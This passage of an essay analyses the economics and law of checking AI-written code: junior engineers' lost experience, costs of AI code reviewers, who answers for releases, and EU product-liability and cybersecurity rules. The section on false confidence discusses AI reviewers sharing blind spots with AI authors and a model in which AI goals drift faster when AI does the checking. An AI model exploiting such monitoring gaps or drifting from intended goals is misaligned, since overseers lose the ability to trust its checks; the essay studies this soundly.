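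In the simpler version of their model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. If people spend half their time on routine work and lose 10% of their experience each year, their experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 units. If agents take over half of that routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls to 2.5 units, and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. Half of that fall would take about seven years, so a company could cut junior jobs for a long time before it noticed a shortage.

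The authors suggest replacing the lost experience with simulated practice, in which an AI system could plant faults in realistic programs and coach junior engineers as they look for them. But they also point out that people can automate any task they can simulate perfectly, so simulation may be least able to teach the skills that remain valuable.

In this model, people learn nothing from checking, which seems too pessimistic, because a junior engineer who investigates why an agent's program failed will learn something about programs. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers with an AI assistant learned less about a new library, especially about debugging. How much junior engineers learn from checking probably depends on whether they investigate faults themselves or ask an agent to do it.

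Evidence about jobs is thin. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their argument, but the research isn't specific to testing or verification and doesn't show that the supply of experienced checkers has fallen. Electronics For You's *Why AI Cannot Take the Blame for a $100 Million Chip Failure* reports that AI is eliminating the jobs in which beginners learn chip verification, but gives no figures. In the same article, Amit Chaurasiya, a verification manager at Qualcomm, says AI is already very good at writing scripts, managing repeated test runs and analysing coverage, but weak at reasoning about a chip's architecture. Junior engineers often do the tasks that AI is good at, and they need to learn to reason about architecture.

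### Cheaper checks by AI

AI also makes checking cheaper. In March 2026, Anthropic said that its automated code reviews cost $15 to $25 each on average and took about 20 minutes. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $20 pays for 12 minutes of reading.

Suppose the company with the reminder program can buy a $20 AI review that catches half of all faults. An engineer still catches four fifths of whatever faults are present.

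| Checks | Chance of a fault | Average gain to the company | Average gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $850 | −$50 |
| AI review | 2.5% | $880 | $430 |
| Engineer | 1% | $730 | $550 |
| Both | 0.5% | $720 | $630 |

The company now has its own reason to do some checking, and society gains a great deal from it. Society would gain still more if the engineer checked the change too. But with fewer faults left to find, the company would profit from the engineer's check only if it expected to bear about 44% of the others' losses, up from 17%. If the engineer and the AI reviewer tend to miss the same faults, the engineer's check is worth less to everyone.

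AI review can also be expensive. At the $20 per review that customers paid in March, reviewing the more than 30,000 changes a day that Anthropic's main codebase was receiving by September would cost over $600,000 a day. Anthropic doesn't pay that price, and small changes get a lighter review. Some of the work is wasted. According to InfoQ, one of the Claude Code team's AI reviewers spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

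There are few figures for what companies spend on checking in total. Chip projects spend about half their time on it, and there is no equally established figure for software. Anthropic said in March that code output per engineer had tripled in a year. If people had to read all of it at the same speed as before, an engineer who used to spend one day a week reviewing code would need three. Cawley (2026) reports in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* that a study found verification "has not kept pace" with the shift to AI-written code.

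### Does AI checking give false confidence?

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to replace expensive human checkers with AI, and warn that this will make the firms' work look safer than it is. An AI checker may accept mistakes made by an AI author similar to it. In their model, AI's goals gradually drift from what people intended, and they drift many times faster when AI does the checking because of a penalty for shared blind spots. They assume the penalty is large and do not measure it.

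OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer based on the same underlying model as the company's coding agent, Codex. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, and 46% of these comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed.

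These results suggest that an AI system can find many faults in its own model's code with little computing, and they don't suggest a very large penalty for reviewing its own model's work. There may be some penalty, because the reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human code as the researchers reduced its computing budget. The test also included only faults that somebody had already found, so it would miss any hidden by a blind spot that Codex and its reviewer share and people haven't noticed. Anthropic's figure that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect has the same limitation, since it doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed.

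AI reviewers also take human time. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to comment only if the expected saving is greater than the cost of a person checking the comment plus the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves $100, checking any comment costs $10, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage. On average, a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves $30, while one with a 15% chance loses $12. Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some real faults, because engineers would start to ignore one that raised too many false alarms.

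### Does checking still depend on human time?

The claim that checking depends on human time is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check that can be fully measured, such as whether a program passes a test, as part of producing the work. Human checking then consists of the checks machines can't yet do. Under this definition, human checking could shrink to almost nothing and still count as the bottleneck.

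The cost of checking does seem to be shrinking. Wang writes that the Claude Code team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. Other companies can now buy much of this process under the name Claude Ship. The team also turns bugs that its reviewer missed into tests for later versions. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, because experts who correct AI produce the data that can replace them. They treat it mainly as a threat to experts' jobs and to the future supply of expertise. But it also means that the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of writing, which weakens their prediction of an ever-widening gap.

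Their assumption no longer holds very well for finding ordinary bugs in code. It is more convincing for deciding what a program should do. An AI reviewer can confirm that the clinic's program sends texts on Sunday, but somebody at the clinic has to say whether that is acceptable. People also still have to take responsibility for a release, even if they did little of the checking.

### Who answers for a release?

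Chip companies rely on AI more and more, but the engineer who approved a design still has to answer for it if the chip fails. Chaurasiya calls this the "sign off paradox". He compares the engineer to the driver of a car with driver-assistance features, and predicts that no AI company will ever take responsibility for a faulty chip.

Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, expect companies that sell AI agents to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when the agents fail. That seems plausible for frequent, small losses, such as mistakes in processing invoices, because a seller can learn the failure rate and charge for it. Chip failures are rare and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so Chaurasiya may well be right about chips for some time.

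Seemann makes a similar argument about software in his October 2026 article. He imagines a company where nobody reads the code and the software has fewer defects than anything people produce. Some defects still get through, and one is serious enough to end up in court. The person who approved the release says that an AI model wrote the bug. The judge replies that a court can't send a model to prison, but it can sentence the person who signed off.

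Seemann is right that not having read the code is unlikely to be much of an excuse, but he treats several kinds of consequence as one. If a fault only wastes its owner's money, somebody may lose a job. His example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $327.6 million spacecraft that NASA lost without anyone breaking the law. If a fault harms other people, they will usually seek compensation from the company, not from the employee who approved the release. Intel, not an individual engineer, paid for the Pentium recall. Prison is much less likely. Seemann cites Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case where individual developers may have to take the blame, but Volkswagen cheated deliberately, so the case is weak evidence of how developers would be treated after an honest bug.

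The person who approves a release may also be unable to judge it. Seemann notes that Denmark approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible, and he expects people to "play the odds" with software in the same way. A driver can at least watch the road, but an engineer who merges 50 changes a day has less than ten minutes for each, even with no other work. The Claude Code team's principle is "You land it, you own it", but making one person responsible helps only if that person has time to check the release and the authority to stop it.

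### Software under EU product-liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly makes software a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, so their claim doesn't depend on whether anyone read the code.

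A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the clinic's program fails to remind a patient about a heart appointment, and she becomes seriously ill because she missed it. If a court finds the program defective, she can claim compensation from the company that sold it. If the clinic had an agent write the program for its own use, the clinic may count as the manufacturer. No contract can remove or limit her right to compensation.

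A company that doesn't understand its own code could find such a case hard to defend. Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an easily understandable form. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. The company may try to rebut either presumption, but it would need someone who can explain what the program did.

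The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so it isn't enough for the company to show that its own tests passed. As AI reviewers improve, companies may find it harder to argue that a bug was undiscoverable.

The company also remains liable for defects it introduces through updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. A company whose agents change its software every day will need to track when that happens.

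EU cybersecurity rules put further pressure on companies to understand their software. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and security holes that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). If nobody has read the code, the company has to find out what went wrong within those three days, probably with help from the agents that wrote it.

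### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive would not solve the problem in the privacy example. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used even partly for them. Strangers who read the patients' appointments have not destroyed or corrupted any data. The patients might instead have a claim under data-protection law, which the directive leaves in place. A clinic that loses business would usually have to rely on its contract with the software company, and that contract may limit what the company must pay. The company may therefore still expect to bear less than a sixth of the others' losses and skip the $200 check.

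The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product remains liable for the product, so it has a reason to check code that the volunteer authors may not have checked.

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

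European politicians disagree about whether AI needs liability rules of its own. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. But the Act works mainly through duties and fines, not compensation for victims. It also regulates AI systems, and a reminder program doesn't become one just because an AI agent wrote it.
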